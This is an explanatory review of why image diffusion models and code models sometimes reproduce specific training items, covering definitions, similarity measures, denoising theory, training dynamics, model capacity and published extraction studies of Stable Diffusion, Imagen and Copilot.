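# Why image and code models reproduce specific training items, and which training choices prevent it

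## What counts as reproducing a training item

Image generators and code assistants are neural networks trained on very large collections of existing pictures and programs. Most of their output is new, but they occasionally produce a near-exact copy of a single training item. This matters to the people who own the item or appear in it, and it interests researchers who want to know how a network can store one particular photograph as well as what it has learned about photographs in general.

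The best-known image case is a portrait of the American evangelist Ann Graham Lotz. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) prompted the openly available image generator Stable Diffusion with only her name, and it reproduced a training photograph captioned "Living in the light with Ann Graham Lotz". The output is grainier than the original and slightly shifted, but it is plainly the same photograph.

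The usual code example is from the summer of 2021, just after GitHub announced its programming assistant Copilot. The programmer Armin Ronacher got Copilot to write out, word for word, the "fast inverse square root" function from the 1999 video game Quake III Arena. Drew DeVault reported this within days in *Is GitHub a derivative work of GPL'd software?* (2021). The function estimates 1/√x and is easy to recognise by its "magic" constant, 0x5F3759DF. *Applying the Chinese Wall Reverse Engineering Technique to Large Language Model Code Editing* (2025) still used a version of Ronacher's test four years later.

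### How the two kinds of model learn

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images. One step of its training goes like this. Take a clean training image x, choose a noise level at random, draw random noise ε of the same size as the image, and mix the two:

x′ = √a · x + √(1 − a) · ε

The number a ranges from 1, which leaves the image clean, down to 0, which leaves only noise. The network receives x′ and the noise level and predicts ε. Training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the squared difference between its prediction and ε, averaged over all images and noise levels. Since x′ contains only the image and the noise, predicting the noise is equivalent to estimating the clean image. To generate a picture, the model starts from random noise and removes it a little at a time. Different starting noise normally gives a different picture.

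A separate language encoder turns the caption into a list of numbers, which the network receives together with the noisy image. The caption hardly matters when the noise is light, because the picture is still visible, but when the noise is heavy, the caption is nearly all the information available, so the network learns to use it to predict what sort of image lies underneath. A user's prompt is later encoded and fed to the network in the same way, which is how three words can lead it from pure noise towards one particular photograph.

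A code model instead learns to predict the next piece of a program. Software first splits the program text into tokens, which are short pieces such as a keyword, a bracket or part of a variable name. At each position, the network uses all the tokens so far to assign a probability to every possible next token. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, which is about 0.02 for a probability of 0.98 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. To write code, the model takes what the programmer has typed, picks a next token, appends it and repeats. Models of ordinary prose learn in the same way, so experiments on them are fairly direct evidence about code models.

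Neither exercise requires or penalises memorisation, and a network that has memorised an item will do very well on it.

### Memorization, regurgitation, extraction and reconstruction

People use "memorization" loosely, which causes much of the argument about it. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) defines the relevant terms for lawyers, and its definitions also suit technical work. A model has memorized a piece of training data if a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that piece can be reconstructed from the model. Reconstruction means getting the copy out by any means, including ones that involve no prompt. Regurgitation is narrower and means that the model outputs a near-exact copy during ordinary generation, whether or not the user wanted one. Extraction is regurgitation that the user set out to get.

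Ronacher's result was an extraction. In *GitHub Copilot and open source laundering* (2022), DeVault, who founded a company that competes with GitHub, acknowledged that the prompt was deliberately suggestive, since it used the function's well-known name and the opening characters "float Q_". He worried that a programmer could get a similar result by accident, just from how they described the code they wanted, which would be regurgitation without extraction. Copilot also produced a licence notice with the wrong terms and the wrong author. The output as a whole therefore matched no file from Quake, but the function inside it did match, which is why the definition requires only a substantial portion of an item.

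On these definitions, memorization happens during training and is a property of the model, while regurgitation and extraction happen later, when somebody uses it. A model can therefore memorize an item that users never see. Cooper and Grimmelmann compare this to Google Books, whose database holds complete scans but permanently withholds one page in every ten from its search snippets. Similarly, a company can filter a model's output to stop a copy from reaching the user, without changing what the model holds.

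Some people dispute that the copy is in the model. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI over articles that ChatGPT had reproduced, OpenAI replied that the newspaper had manipulated its prompts. The economist Tyler Cowen joked that if you measure a toothpick in exactly the right way and translate the measurement into English, you can find today's lead article in it. Cooper and Grimmelmann answer that the person measuring the toothpick supplies all the information. They compare it to a program that outputs whatever one types into it, which can produce any article but has memorized none. The name "Ann Graham Lotz", by contrast, fits an endless number of possible pictures, but Stable Diffusion returned one particular photograph from its training set. The information missing from the name must have come from the model.

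That reply seems right for a three-word prompt. It is weaker when the prompt is longer and contains more of the answer, and tests of code models often supply many lines. Nasr and colleagues partly guard against this problem in their definition of extraction, which requires a procedure that recovers the image without receiving it as input. Work on code also needs a comparison with a model that never saw the item.

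### When two images count as the same

A generated image almost never matches a training image pixel for pixel, so researchers have to decide how similar the two must be to count as a copy. The simplest measure is pixel distance. Nasr and colleagues subtract one image from the other at every pixel, square the differences, average them and take the square root. With brightness scaled from 0 to 1, identical images have a distance of 0, and the researchers count any pair below a chosen threshold as a copy. The Lotz pair has a distance of 0.031, an average difference of about 8 steps on the 0-to-255 scale that most image files use.

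The same team asked Stable Diffusion for "A Photograph of Barack Obama". The result was recognisably Obama, but the four nearest training images were each more than 0.3 away, roughly ten times the distance of the Lotz copy, so the portrait does not count as a copy under this measure. The model had presumably trained on many pictures of Obama, and it combined what they have in common into a new one. Cooper and Grimmelmann treat a picture of Darth Vader having a bicycle accident in Telford the same way. The character is unmistakable, but no such picture existed for the model to copy. They allow that the helmet alone might closely match one in a training image, which researchers would miss because they generally compare whole images. A new portrait can still do harm, for example to the sitter's privacy, but it is not evidence that the model holds one specific photograph.

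Pixel distance can produce both false matches and missed copies. Two unrelated pictures with large grey backgrounds score as close because most of their pixels agree. To avoid such false matches when comparing generated images with one another, Nasr and colleagues cut each image into 16 tiles and scored each pair by its worst-matching tile. A copy that the model has slightly cropped or enlarged can score as far from its original because hardly any pixels still line up. The team accepted these misses. Nicholas Carlini, one of its members, later explained that for privacy work he prefers a lower bound nobody can dispute to a best estimate.

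They also counted each image's near-duplicates in the training set. Under their formal definition, an image is memorized at level k only if at most k training images, including itself, lie within the threshold. Reproducing a logo that appears ten thousand times in the training set is less surprising than reproducing a snapshot that appears twice, though the difference may not matter to the logo's owner.

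Many other studies use SSCD similarity, a score from a neural network built to detect copied images. The network turns each image into a list of numbers and is trained to give an image and its edited versions (cropped, recoloured, blurred) nearly the same list. Two images with matching lists score close to 1, and unrelated images score close to 0. Scores above about 0.5 suggest copying. SSCD handles crops and shifts much better than pixel distance does, but its scores are harder to interpret because a similarity of 0.55 does not correspond directly to a difference in brightness, as a pixel distance of 0.031 does. Someone still has to check borderline pairs by eye.

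### Exact, template and partial copies

The Lotz photograph is an exact copy, meaning that the model reproduces the whole picture with only small blemishes. *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (Webster, 2023) describes a second kind, the template copy, which keeps the layout but changes certain details. In its main example, a company selling flooring online photographs a furnished room once and publishes the picture hundreds of times with a different carpet colour in each. The model then reproduces the room and its furniture, but the carpet can vary.

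Template copies are easy to miss because the generated room may not match the training image paired with the prompt. Many captions lead to the same room, and one caption can lead to several. Webster therefore searched the roughly two billion training images for the nearest match, masked out the region that varies, and compared the rest. The model stores the part that all those catalogue pictures share, so what it copies is arguably somewhere between a specific item and a general pattern.

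Partial copies are harder still. Webster often saw patches of a training image copied unchanged into different places in the output, and his masking method does not handle them. It also failed on outputs that were slightly different crops of a training image, which any viewer would call copies. One Midjourney picture just missed his threshold for an exact match (a squared pixel error of 0.12, slightly looser than the threshold Nasr and colleagues chose), even though the model produced practically the same picture every time. Any count of copied images depends on which of these kinds the measure detects.

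### Copies of code

The standard test for code is to give the model the beginning of a training item and check whether it produces the rest. In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) took functions of 10 to 50 lines from the training data and prompted each model with the function's opening line and up to 250 tokens of the text before it. The model continued by greedy decoding, always taking the most probable next token, so that the same prompt gives the same output each time. They compared the output with the original using BLEU, a measure of how many short runs of tokens two texts share, and counted a score of 0.75 or more as a near-verbatim copy.

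A model can produce a match on this test without having memorized the item, because much code is boilerplate and a competent model may write the expected ten lines without having seen that file. An item therefore counts as memorized only if the model that trained on it reproduces it and an otherwise similar model that did not train on it fails to. Training a large model twice costs too much, so Meeus and colleagues compared each model with an earlier checkpoint of itself, saved before the data in question was introduced. On one collection of Python functions, the open model OLMo-3-32B gave near-verbatim completions for 1.6% of them, but the earlier checkpoint did so for 1.2%. Some of that 1.2% may be predictable boilerplate, and some may be copied from near-identical code in the earlier data. Either way, the 1.6% figure is a poor measure of what the model memorized from this collection.

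A model can also copy what a program does without copying its wording, which has no close counterpart in pictures. Renaming variables and rearranging statements can leave a program's behaviour unchanged. In an example from Meeus and colleagues, OLMo-3-32B wrote a function with a BLEU score of only 0.26 against the training original. When an AI coding agent ran both functions on a range of inputs, the outputs agreed 80% of the time, because the model had reproduced the original's hard-coded rules in new wording. The outputs of the earlier checkpoint's version never agreed with the original's. The owner of a proprietary trading rule might well mind this kind of copying more than copied wording, but it falls outside memorization as defined above, which requires a near-exact copy.

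### Why a copy is a matter of probability

With greedy decoding, a prompt either always reproduces a passage or never does. Most products instead draw each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so the same prompt can produce a copy one time and something else the next. The probability of producing the whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the correct tokens before it. If a passage has 50 tokens and the model gives each correct one a probability of 0.98, about 36% of samples will reproduce it in full (0.98^50). At 0.90 per token, the figure drops to about 0.5%.

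Greedy decoding would hide that difference. The correct token is the most probable one at every position in both cases, so the test finds a perfect copy both times. It can also miss a passage that the model reproduces under random sampling. Suppose 49 of a passage's 50 tokens each have probability 0.98, and the remaining one has probability 0.45 while a wrong token has 0.55. Greedy decoding always picks the wrong token there, so the test finds no exact copy, yet about one random sample in six contains the full passage. Cooper and Grimmelmann cite this weakness of single-answer tests from the technical literature and note that sending the same prompt repeatedly produces more copied text.

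The same is true of image models, where the chance comes from the starting noise. Some copies appear only after a few different starts, so Webster generated several images per caption and kept the closest match. If a passage appears in 0.5% of samples, most people who send the prompt once won't see it, but someone who sends it 200 times has about a 63% chance of seeing it at least once.

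## Theory: why a perfect fit would copy, and why trained models mostly do not

Diffusion models are trained to remove noise from images, and this task has an exact best solution that can be written as a short formula. A network that reached this solution could output only its training images. In practice, networks do not reach it, and theorists disagree about why.

### The best possible denoiser

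Dividing the noisy image in the earlier mixing formula by √a gives a simpler version, y = x + s·ε. Here s = √((1 − a)/a) is the noise level, which is 0 for a clean image and grows without limit as the image disappears. Training penalises squared error, and the estimate of x with the smallest expected squared error is always an average. It takes every image that could lie under the noise and weights each by its probability given y. The training loss involves only the training images x₁ to xₙ, so the average does too:

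D(y) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each weight wᵢ is proportional to exp(−‖y − xᵢ‖² / 2s²), and the weights add up to 1. *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle* (Dodson, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the solution in this form. The score, which is the direction that makes a noisy image more probable, is then (D(y) − y)/s². This is the empirical score because D averages over only the training images. Averaging over the whole population from which those images were sampled would give the true score.

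An example with one-pixel images makes the behaviour easy to see. Let the training set be −1 and +1. The weight on +1 is exp(2y/s²) times the weight on −1, and the average works out as

D(y) = tanh(y/s²)

where tanh is an S-shaped function running from −1 to +1. At noise level s = 0.5, a noisy value of y = 0.3 gives weights of 0.92 and 0.08, so the denoiser returns 0.83. At s = 0.2 the same y gives almost exactly 1. With less noise, 0.3 is much more likely to have started at +1 than at −1, and the average collapses onto the nearer training point.

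Generation lowers the noise level in steps. When it falls from s to s′, y moves to D(y) + (s′/s)(y − D(y)), which keeps only the fraction s′/s of the estimated noise. If y = 0.3 at s = 0.5, a step to s = 0.2 moves y to 0.62. The denoiser now returns 1 to within rounding error, and the last step, to s = 0, outputs that value. Any positive start ends at +1 and any negative start at −1. In *Memorization and Regularization in Generative Diffusion Models*, Baptista, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025) prove that, in general, this kind of generation, which adds no fresh noise, returns training samples when the model uses the exact solution.

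### What extra copies and unique captions do to it

Now suppose the training set holds 100 copies of +1 and still only one −1. Every copy contributes its own weight, so the balance shifts a hundredfold towards +1 and the denoiser becomes

D(y) = tanh(y/s² + ½ ln 100)

The extra term is about 2.3. The table shows its effect at y = −0.3, a value closer to −1.

| Noise level s | D(−0.3), one copy of each | D(−0.3), 100 copies of +1 |
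|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.07 | +0.98 |
| 0.5 | −0.83 | +0.80 |
| 0.2 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

The copies dominate while the noise is heavy or moderate and have no influence once it is light. By then most trajectories have already moved toward +1, so an exact fit would output +1 in 100 of every 101 samples and −1 in the other. Duplication changes how often a perfect fit outputs an item, but a perfect fit also copies items that aren't duplicated. The formula alone therefore can't explain why real models copy some duplicated pictures but not most others.

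For a given caption, the formula averages only over training images that carry it. If a single image does, its weight is 1 whatever the noise looks like, and the best denoiser returns that image even from pure noise. In the one-pixel example, a caption that belongs only to +1 makes D equal to 1 at every y, including y = −5. Baptista and colleagues confirm that the exact solution still returns training samples when the model is conditioned on extra information. Long captions are often unique, so a perfect fit would reproduce the matching training image for an enormous number of them. A trained network may instead treat a unique caption much like similar captions and blend what it learned from all of them.

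### Lower loss through copying, if the network has room

*Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2025) shows why a larger training set is not enough to bring the two scores together at light noise. The true score always has a training loss at least as high as the empirical score's, and the difference equals the average squared distance between the two scores at noisy training images. For data in well-separated clusters, the paper proves that this gap is at least of order d/s², where d is the number of values in an image, unless the number of training images grows exponentially with d. Even a 32 by 32 pixel colour picture has a d of 3,072. The gap arises because a denoiser that has stored the training image can remove light noise from it completely, whereas one that has learned only what images generally look like can only estimate some of the detail.

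So with a large enough network, a better optimiser makes copying more likely. The paper also constructs a network for the empirical score whose number of parameters grows roughly in proportion to the number of training images, and one for the true score whose size does not depend on that number. This formalises the capacity explanation, that a model with too few parameters to fit every individual image can learn only what the images share.

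The theorem is weaker than the abstract suggests. It gives network sizes that are sufficient, so it does not rule out a smaller network that also fits the empirical score. The network for the true score is also "compact" only in a limited sense, because its size can grow exponentially with d as the required accuracy rises. The paper's experiments do give some support to the idea that extra capacity leads to copying. On synthetic two-dimensional data, a small network missed the pattern, a larger one produced new points that fit it, and the largest copied training points. On 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32 colour photographs, removing a fifth of a trained model's attention heads and briefly retraining it cut the share of copies from 74% to 69%. Removing heads at random cut it to 67%, so the small benefit probably came more from the lost capacity than from the choice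 of heads.

### Steep functions and the middle of the noise range

To fit the training set perfectly, even a network with enough parameters has to learn a function with very steep slopes. In the one-pixel example, the slope of the denoiser at y = 0 is 1/s². That is 4 at s = 0.5, 25 at s = 0.2 and 10,000 at s = 0.01, where a tiny change in the input switches the output from one training point to the other. The slope of the score grows even faster, as 1/s⁴. The true score of a smooth population has no such abrupt changes. Neural networks tend to learn slowly varying functions first, so they get close to the true score long before they can reproduce the empirical one.

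A caption unique to one image removes this difficulty, at least in the formula. The best denoiser for that caption returns the same picture for every y, so its slope is zero. The network only has to learn which picture goes with the caption.

Dodson and colleagues found that copying depends on what a diffusion model does at medium noise levels. If steepness alone caused copying, it would depend on the lightest noise instead. They trained one model on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and another on 50,000. The first copied training images in 92.2% of its samples and the second in none. They then generated images with one model but switched to the other for part of the noise range. Using the 50,000-image model only at medium noise levels (0.14 to 8.4, on a scale from 0.002 to 80) reduced copying from 92.2% to zero. Using the 1,000-image model only at those levels raised it from zero to 92.2%. Switching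 models at light or heavy noise made almost no difference.

Their explanation depends on which noisy images the network is trained on. In a space with thousands of dimensions, noise of level s moves an image by almost exactly s√d, so the noisy versions of one training image form a thin shell around it. At light noise, the shells are small and separate, so a noisy version of a new image falls outside all of them, and training does not determine the network's output there. At heavy noise, the shells also cover noisy versions of new images, but the best denoiser still blends many training images. At intermediate noise, the shells cover much of the space and the best denoiser already gives most weight to a single training image, so a network that fits its training data well will also pull new inputs towards that image. The 1,000-image model was consistent with this explanation. It behaved very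 differently from the exact solution at the lightest noise, but by that stage of generation the image had already settled near a training image.

When the team left noise levels 1 to 5 out of training on 2,000 pictures of cars, copying fell from 78.8% to 0.7% and image quality improved. This is good evidence that the middle noise levels cause copying in small models. Nobody has yet shown that the same levels matter in a captioned model trained on billions of images, where the caption can single out a picture before any of it is visible.

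### How long it takes a model to start copying

The most thoroughly tested explanation is that training ends before copying begins. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion models on between 128 and 32,768 face photographs from the CelebA collection, reduced to 32-by-32-pixel greyscale. The networks had 1, 4 or 16 million parameters, depending on the number of channels in each layer. At 40 points during each run, the team generated 10,000 faces. They measured quality with FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images, and counted a face as a copy if it was at least three times closer to its nearest training image than to the second nearest.

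With the 4-million-parameter network, good faces appeared after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the number of training images n. Copying began at about 300·n steps, so the period in which the model makes good new faces without copying grows with the dataset. A model trained on 1,024 faces produced no copies after 190,000 steps, but after 1.62 million steps nearly half its output was copied. For 32,768 faces, 300·n is almost 10 million steps, and even after 11 million the model's loss on unseen faces was still close to its loss on the training faces. By the same figures, a model trained on about 330 faces would start copying as soon as its faces looked good.

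Doubling the network's width halved both the number of steps it needed to make good faces and the number before it began to copy, so the dataset size at which the two times meet hardly changed. The team tested only three widths, all tiny by commercial standards, and mostly used plain gradient descent instead of Adam, the optimiser that most developers choose. With Adam on synthetic data, everything happened sooner but the pattern was the same.

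Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, independently found that the training time before copying begins is proportional to dataset size, both in image models with about half a billion parameters and in diffusion models that generate text. They also trained two models on sets of 2,048 faces with no images in common, and started both from identical noise. The two models produced nearly identical faces until copying began, and then each moved towards its own training set. What they learned before copying began was therefore evidently common to both sets of faces, and they learned the details of specific pictures later.

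The specific part takes longer in proportion to n because each image makes up only 1/n of the training loss. To copy an image, a network has to learn a small local pull towards it, and the signal for learning that pull is only 1/n as strong as the signal for features that all the images share. Favero and colleagues turn this argument into a lower bound on the copying time for kernel regression, a simplified learner that they can analyse exactly. Bonnaire and colleagues derive the same two timescales for a two-layer network whose first layer stays fixed at random values. In their model, the network also can't memorize the images, however long it trains, once they outnumber its parameters.

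The early phase is useful only if there are enough examples to learn from. Favero and colleagues also trained models on strings from an artificial grammar that takes roughly 4,000 examples to learn. A model trained on 16,384 strings wrote correct new strings well before it began to copy, but one trained on 256, too few to learn the grammar, wrote correct strings only once it was copying training strings.

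### Equal repetition and unequal duplication

When Bonnaire and colleagues state firmly that data repetition does not cause memorization, they mean that copying does not start after a fixed number of repetitions per image. This does not contradict the idea that duplicated images are at special risk. In their main runs, each step used 512 images, so training on a larger dataset repeated each face less often. Copying at 300·n steps could therefore have meant that it starts after a fixed number of repetitions, about 150,000 per face. To check, they trained more models using the entire dataset at every step. Each face had then been repeated equally often at any given step, but larger datasets still delayed copying in proportion to their size. On faces, this check covered only datasets of 128 to 512 images.

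Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, trained on CIFAR-10 with batch sizes from 16 to 128 and found that doubling the batch size halved the number of steps before copying began. This fits the fixed-viewings account better, but Favero and colleagues had reported that batch size made essentially no difference. The experiments used different optimisers and batch sizes, and nobody has yet reconciled their results. The number of viewings may well matter only in some training regimes.

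In all these experiments every image appeared equally often, so neither result shows much about the effect of duplicates. The test for copies would also have missed a duplicated picture, since a copy of it is equally close to its nearest and second-nearest training images. But the 1/n argument can be extended to duplicates. If k of the n training images are the same picture, that picture makes up k/n of the loss, and the time needed to learn the pull towards it should be roughly proportional to n/k instead of n. For 100 copies in a set of 32,768, the CelebA figures would give 300 × 32,768 / 100, or about 98,000 steps. The model would start to copy that picture at about the time it learned to make good faces, and would need nearly 10 million steps to start copying the rest. Neither team tested this extrapolation, and similar pictures could speed up or slow down one another's learning. If it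 is roughly right, an image's risk of being copied depends on its share of the training data, which does not change when every image is repeated equally often.

### Which brake matters most

Marion and Wu consider it "largely resolved" why large diffusion models do not copy. They argue that the number of training steps before copying begins grows with the dataset, and that large datasets push it beyond any training budget. Extrapolating from their CelebA results, a model trained on a billion images would begin to copy after 300 billion steps. Wider networks and better optimisers would reduce that number, but even a thousandfold reduction would leave 300 million steps. Their own runs used 2,048 to 16,384 images and models of 3 to 201 million parameters. Larger models began to copy sooner but made better images before that point, whereas shrinking the dataset made the images worse. The ratio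 of capacity to data therefore does not decide everything, since both changes raise it.

Other researchers emphasize different obstacles to an exact fit. Marion and Wu describe work by Wu and colleagues (2025) showing that large training steps keep a network from settling into the very narrow minimum where the exact solution lies. They also cite two proofs, by Li and colleagues (2025) and Shen and colleagues (2026), which start from the idea that realistic images occupy a thin surface within the space of all possible pixel values. Learning where that surface lies is easier than learning how the data are distributed along it, so a model can place new images on the surface before it can pick out individual training images. Others credit the architecture, since convolutional networks process small patches the same way everywhere and can recombine patches from different pictures. Dodson and colleagues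 report that researchers also disagree about whether the randomness of training helps prevent an exact fit.

For small datasets, there is a strong case that limited training time, not limited capacity, prevents copying. The same network that makes new images goes on to copy if training continues, so it must have had the capacity all along. This reasoning doesn't extend to models trained on billions of images, because no one has trained one long enough to see whether copying would ever become widespread. Limited time and limited capacity would both result in very little copying at that scale, and the available experiments can't separate them. Marion and Wu acknowledge that their findings may not all hold at larger scale.

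A law about the average image does not explain why a model copies particular images. Stable Diffusion was trained on far too much data for widespread copying, yet it still reproduced the portrait of Ann Graham Lotz. An explanation must identify something that distinguishes that portrait from other images, such as a larger share of the training data or a unique caption.

### How much a language model can store

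Capacity is easier to measure in language models because they assign an explicit probability to every text. A model that gives a passage probability p can compress it to −log₂ p bits. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measure how many fewer bits the trained model needs for a passage than a reference model that has learned only the general patterns. The difference is the information the trained model holds about that particular passage. This is broader than memorization as defined above, because a model can hold 20 bits about a passage without being able to reproduce it.

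The team trained small models on random strings, which contain no general patterns to learn. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from 2,048 possibilities, or 11 bits per token and 704 bits per string. As the dataset grew, the total information stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.86 million parameters held about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 complete strings. Doubling the numerical precision of the parameters raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

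The linear growth with model size is more dependable than the number of bits stored per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 bits per parameter in another family of models that had to learn random labels. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured adapters, small sets of extra parameters that developers train while leaving the main model unchanged. On one language model, an adapter stored at least 2.0 bits per parameter.

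At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could store about 29 billion bits. Morris and colleagues mention a model of that size that trained on 15 trillion tokens, which leaves 0.002 bits per token, too little to store most of the training text word for word. But 29 billion bits would still be enough for 40 million of those random strings, and ordinary prose takes fewer bits because much of it is predictable. The capacity limit means a model can keep only some of its training text, but it doesn't determine which items the model keeps.

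Models trained on small sets of carefully deduplicated real text could complete every training passage from its first half. As the training sets grew, the success rate fell until it matched the rate on unseen passages, so general knowledge of the language accounted for the remaining successes. Some models retained traces of their training passages but could not reproduce them. In one case, a simple test separated training passages from unseen ones almost perfectly (an F1 score of 0.97), although every attempt to extract the training passages failed.

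The main caution for code models is that real code datasets contain many duplicates, which the experiment excluded. Only the general principle carries over to image models, because the 3.6-bit figure comes from a different architecture and training task, and a picture can count as a copy even if some pixels are wrong.

### Why some memorization may be useful

Vitaly Feldman, in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020), argued that memorizing some data is necessary for accuracy, whereas the explanations so far treat memorization as something that happens if nothing prevents it. His argument concerns classifiers, which assign labels to examples. Suppose the data fall into many small groups, such as unusual breeds or odd camera angles, and many of these groups appear in the training set only once. To label a new member of such a group, the classifier has only that one example to draw on.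 There is no way to tell in advance which lone examples represent a real group and which are mistakes, so the most accurate strategy is to fit them all. Each group is rare, but together they can make up a substantial share of future cases, so a classifier that ignores them will make more errors.

Feldman's classifier has to memorize a label, in the sense that it gets an example right only because that example was in its training set. It does not have to be able to reproduce the example. Similarly, an image model that has seen one photograph of a little-known person would need to retain something about the face to draw that person again, but not the background or the exact pose. Feldman's argument therefore gives a reason for models to hold information about rare items, but only a weak reason to expect near-exact copies of them. It also has little bearing on heavily duplicated pictures, which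 are not rare in the training data.

In code, useful knowledge sometimes includes exact text from the training data. A programmer who calls an obscure library needs the function's exact name and its arguments in the right order, and a model that has seen them in only one file has to memorize them to help. That would justify memorizing one line of the file, but not the code around it.

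## Tests of released image generators

Tests of released image generators offer some evidence that a model copies a particular picture because the picture makes up a large share of the training data or because its caption is distinctive. But researchers designed most of these tests to find copies, not to explain them.

### A search among duplicated pictures

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, who extracted the portrait of Ann Graham Lotz, ran the largest search. They tested Stable Diffusion 1.4, which has 890 million parameters and was trained on 160 million images. Trying every training caption would have taken too much computation, so they focused on images with many near-duplicates. They found these with CLIP, a network that turns an image or a caption into a list of numbers, by counting two images as near-duplicates if their lists were very similar. They then generated 500 images from the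 caption of each of the 350,000 most duplicated images, or 175 million in all. They used fewer and larger denoising steps than usual, which made generation about ten times faster but lowered image quality.

The researchers identified likely copies before comparing any outputs with the training set. If a caption keeps producing the same picture from different starting noise, it has probably triggered a memorized image, so they flagged a caption when at least 10 of its 500 outputs were nearly identical. They then found 94 outputs within a pixel distance of 0.15 of a training image and confirmed by eye that all 94 were copies. They also checked the 1,000 most suspicious outputs by hand and found 13 more, for a total of 107. Of these, 58% were photographs of a recognizable person, 17% were products for sale and 14% were logos or posters.

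That is about one copy for every 3,300 captions, even though the search covered only the most duplicated pictures. Heavy duplication is clearly not enough to make a model copy a picture. The true number of copies is higher than 107, because the method misses any picture that appears in fewer than 10 of the 500 outputs. In *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts*, Yarkoni, Sharif and Livni (2025) describe copies that they saw only once.

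Most of the copied images had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training set, and Carlini and colleagues conclude that duplication is a major factor. They acknowledge that their search targeted duplicated images, so it was bound to find copies of those. To look for other copies, they tried to extract the 10,000 most unusual images in Stable Diffusion's training set and got none. They measured how unusual an image was by the average distance from its CLIP embedding to those of its 1,000 nearest neighbours.

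The difference between 107 copies and zero is weaker evidence for the effect of duplication than it looks. If Stable Diffusion copied unusual pictures as often as duplicated ones, 10,000 attempts would produce only about three copies on average, with about a 5% chance of producing none. The claim that duplication leads to copying therefore rests more on theory and controlled training than on this search.

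### What the comparison with Imagen can show

The same team, most of whom worked at Google or its sister company DeepMind, also tested Imagen, a Google model with 2 billion parameters that the public could not download. They tried only the 1,000 most duplicated captions, and Imagen reproduced training images for 23 of them. They also tried the 500 most unusual images and extracted three. These three show that a large model trained on captioned images can memorize an image that appears only once in its training set.

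Imagen's rate of 23 in 1,000 is about 75 times Stable Diffusion's, but some of the gap may reflect more training copies of each picture tested on Imagen. Imagen's captions came from its 1,000 most duplicated images, and Stable Diffusion's came from its 350,000 most duplicated. A fair comparison would use Stable Diffusion's top 1,000. The test on unusual images avoids this problem because Stable Diffusion's 10,000 include its 500 most unusual, but three reproduced images are too few to measure the difference well.

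Even if Imagen does copy more, the comparison doesn't show why. Carlini and colleagues attribute the difference to Imagen's larger capacity, and add that it also trained for more iterations on a smaller dataset. Any of the three could be responsible, since there are theoretical reasons to expect each to increase copying. Separating their effects requires training many models that differ in one respect at a time, which the team had the resources to do only with small models.

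### Duplicated pictures with different captions

Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models*, investigated which duplicated pictures Stable Diffusion copies. They took 8 million consecutive images from LAION, the public collection of captioned web images used to train Stable Diffusion. They chose consecutive images instead of a random sample because LAION groups similar web addresses together, which makes neighbouring images more likely to be duplicates. They linked every pair of images with an SSCD similarity above 0.7 and kept the groups with at least 250 members. This left about 50 groups with some 45,000 images in total. Each group was essentially one picture repeated hundreds of times.

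For each cluster of duplicate pictures, the researchers measured how alike the captions were by multiplying CLIP's similarity score for two captions by the proportion of words the two had in common. They then prompted Stable Diffusion 1.4 with forty captions from each cluster. The model reproduced some of the pictures (with similarity above 0.4), but only from clusters whose captions were alike. It generally did not reproduce pictures that appeared hundreds of times under varied captions.

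A model that fit its training data exactly would instead return a picture for any caption that belonged to it alone. A likely explanation is that networks learn the link between a caption and a picture gradually. Hundreds of examples with the same caption all strengthen one link, whereas hundreds of different captions each provide a single weak example. But the captions came from websites rather than researchers, and pictures that always appear with the same text may differ from other duplicated pictures in other ways. Fifty clusters is also a small sample. Somepalli and colleagues later varied the captions in training experiments, which provide better evidence of cause.

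Webster examined his own set of copies and also found that pictures Stable Diffusion copied exactly had repeated captions more often than other heavily duplicated pictures did.

Webster also noticed that a memorized caption often produces a recognisable picture after a single denoising step, while other captions give only a blur. The formula for the best denoiser predicts this for a caption that belongs to only one picture. He used this observation to search for copies with much less computation. He took the 2 million most duplicated captions, ran the network once on each, and kept the 30,000 for which it removed the most noise. For each of these, he then took one step from each of four random starts and checked whether the same edges appeared every time. He estimated that this second stage needs about 2,000 times fewer runs of the network than generating 500 full images per caption. He found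 roughly as many exact copies as Carlini and colleagues had.

### Template copies across several models

Webster also found template copies, such as the catalogue room whose carpet changes colour. He then took the prompts that had produced copies from Stable Diffusion 1 and tried them on other models. The table gives the number of copies he confirmed. The third column covers outputs that match the training image whose caption he used as the prompt, and the fourth covers outputs that match a different training image.

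| Model | Deduplicated training data? | Exact copy, same caption | Exact copy, other caption | Template copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | No | 71 | 37 | 45 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | Yes | 4 | 0 | 21 |
| DeepFloyd IF | Yes | 2 | 0 | 15 |
| Midjourney v4 | Unknown | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| OpenJourney | No | 73 | 14 | 29 |
| Realistic Vision | No | 90 | 15 | 32 |

The last two are versions of Stable Diffusion 1 that other developers trained further on their own pictures. Both still reproduced the training images that the original model copied, and Realistic Vision produced more exact copies than the original. Further training on new pictures evidently doesn't always erase what a model has memorized.

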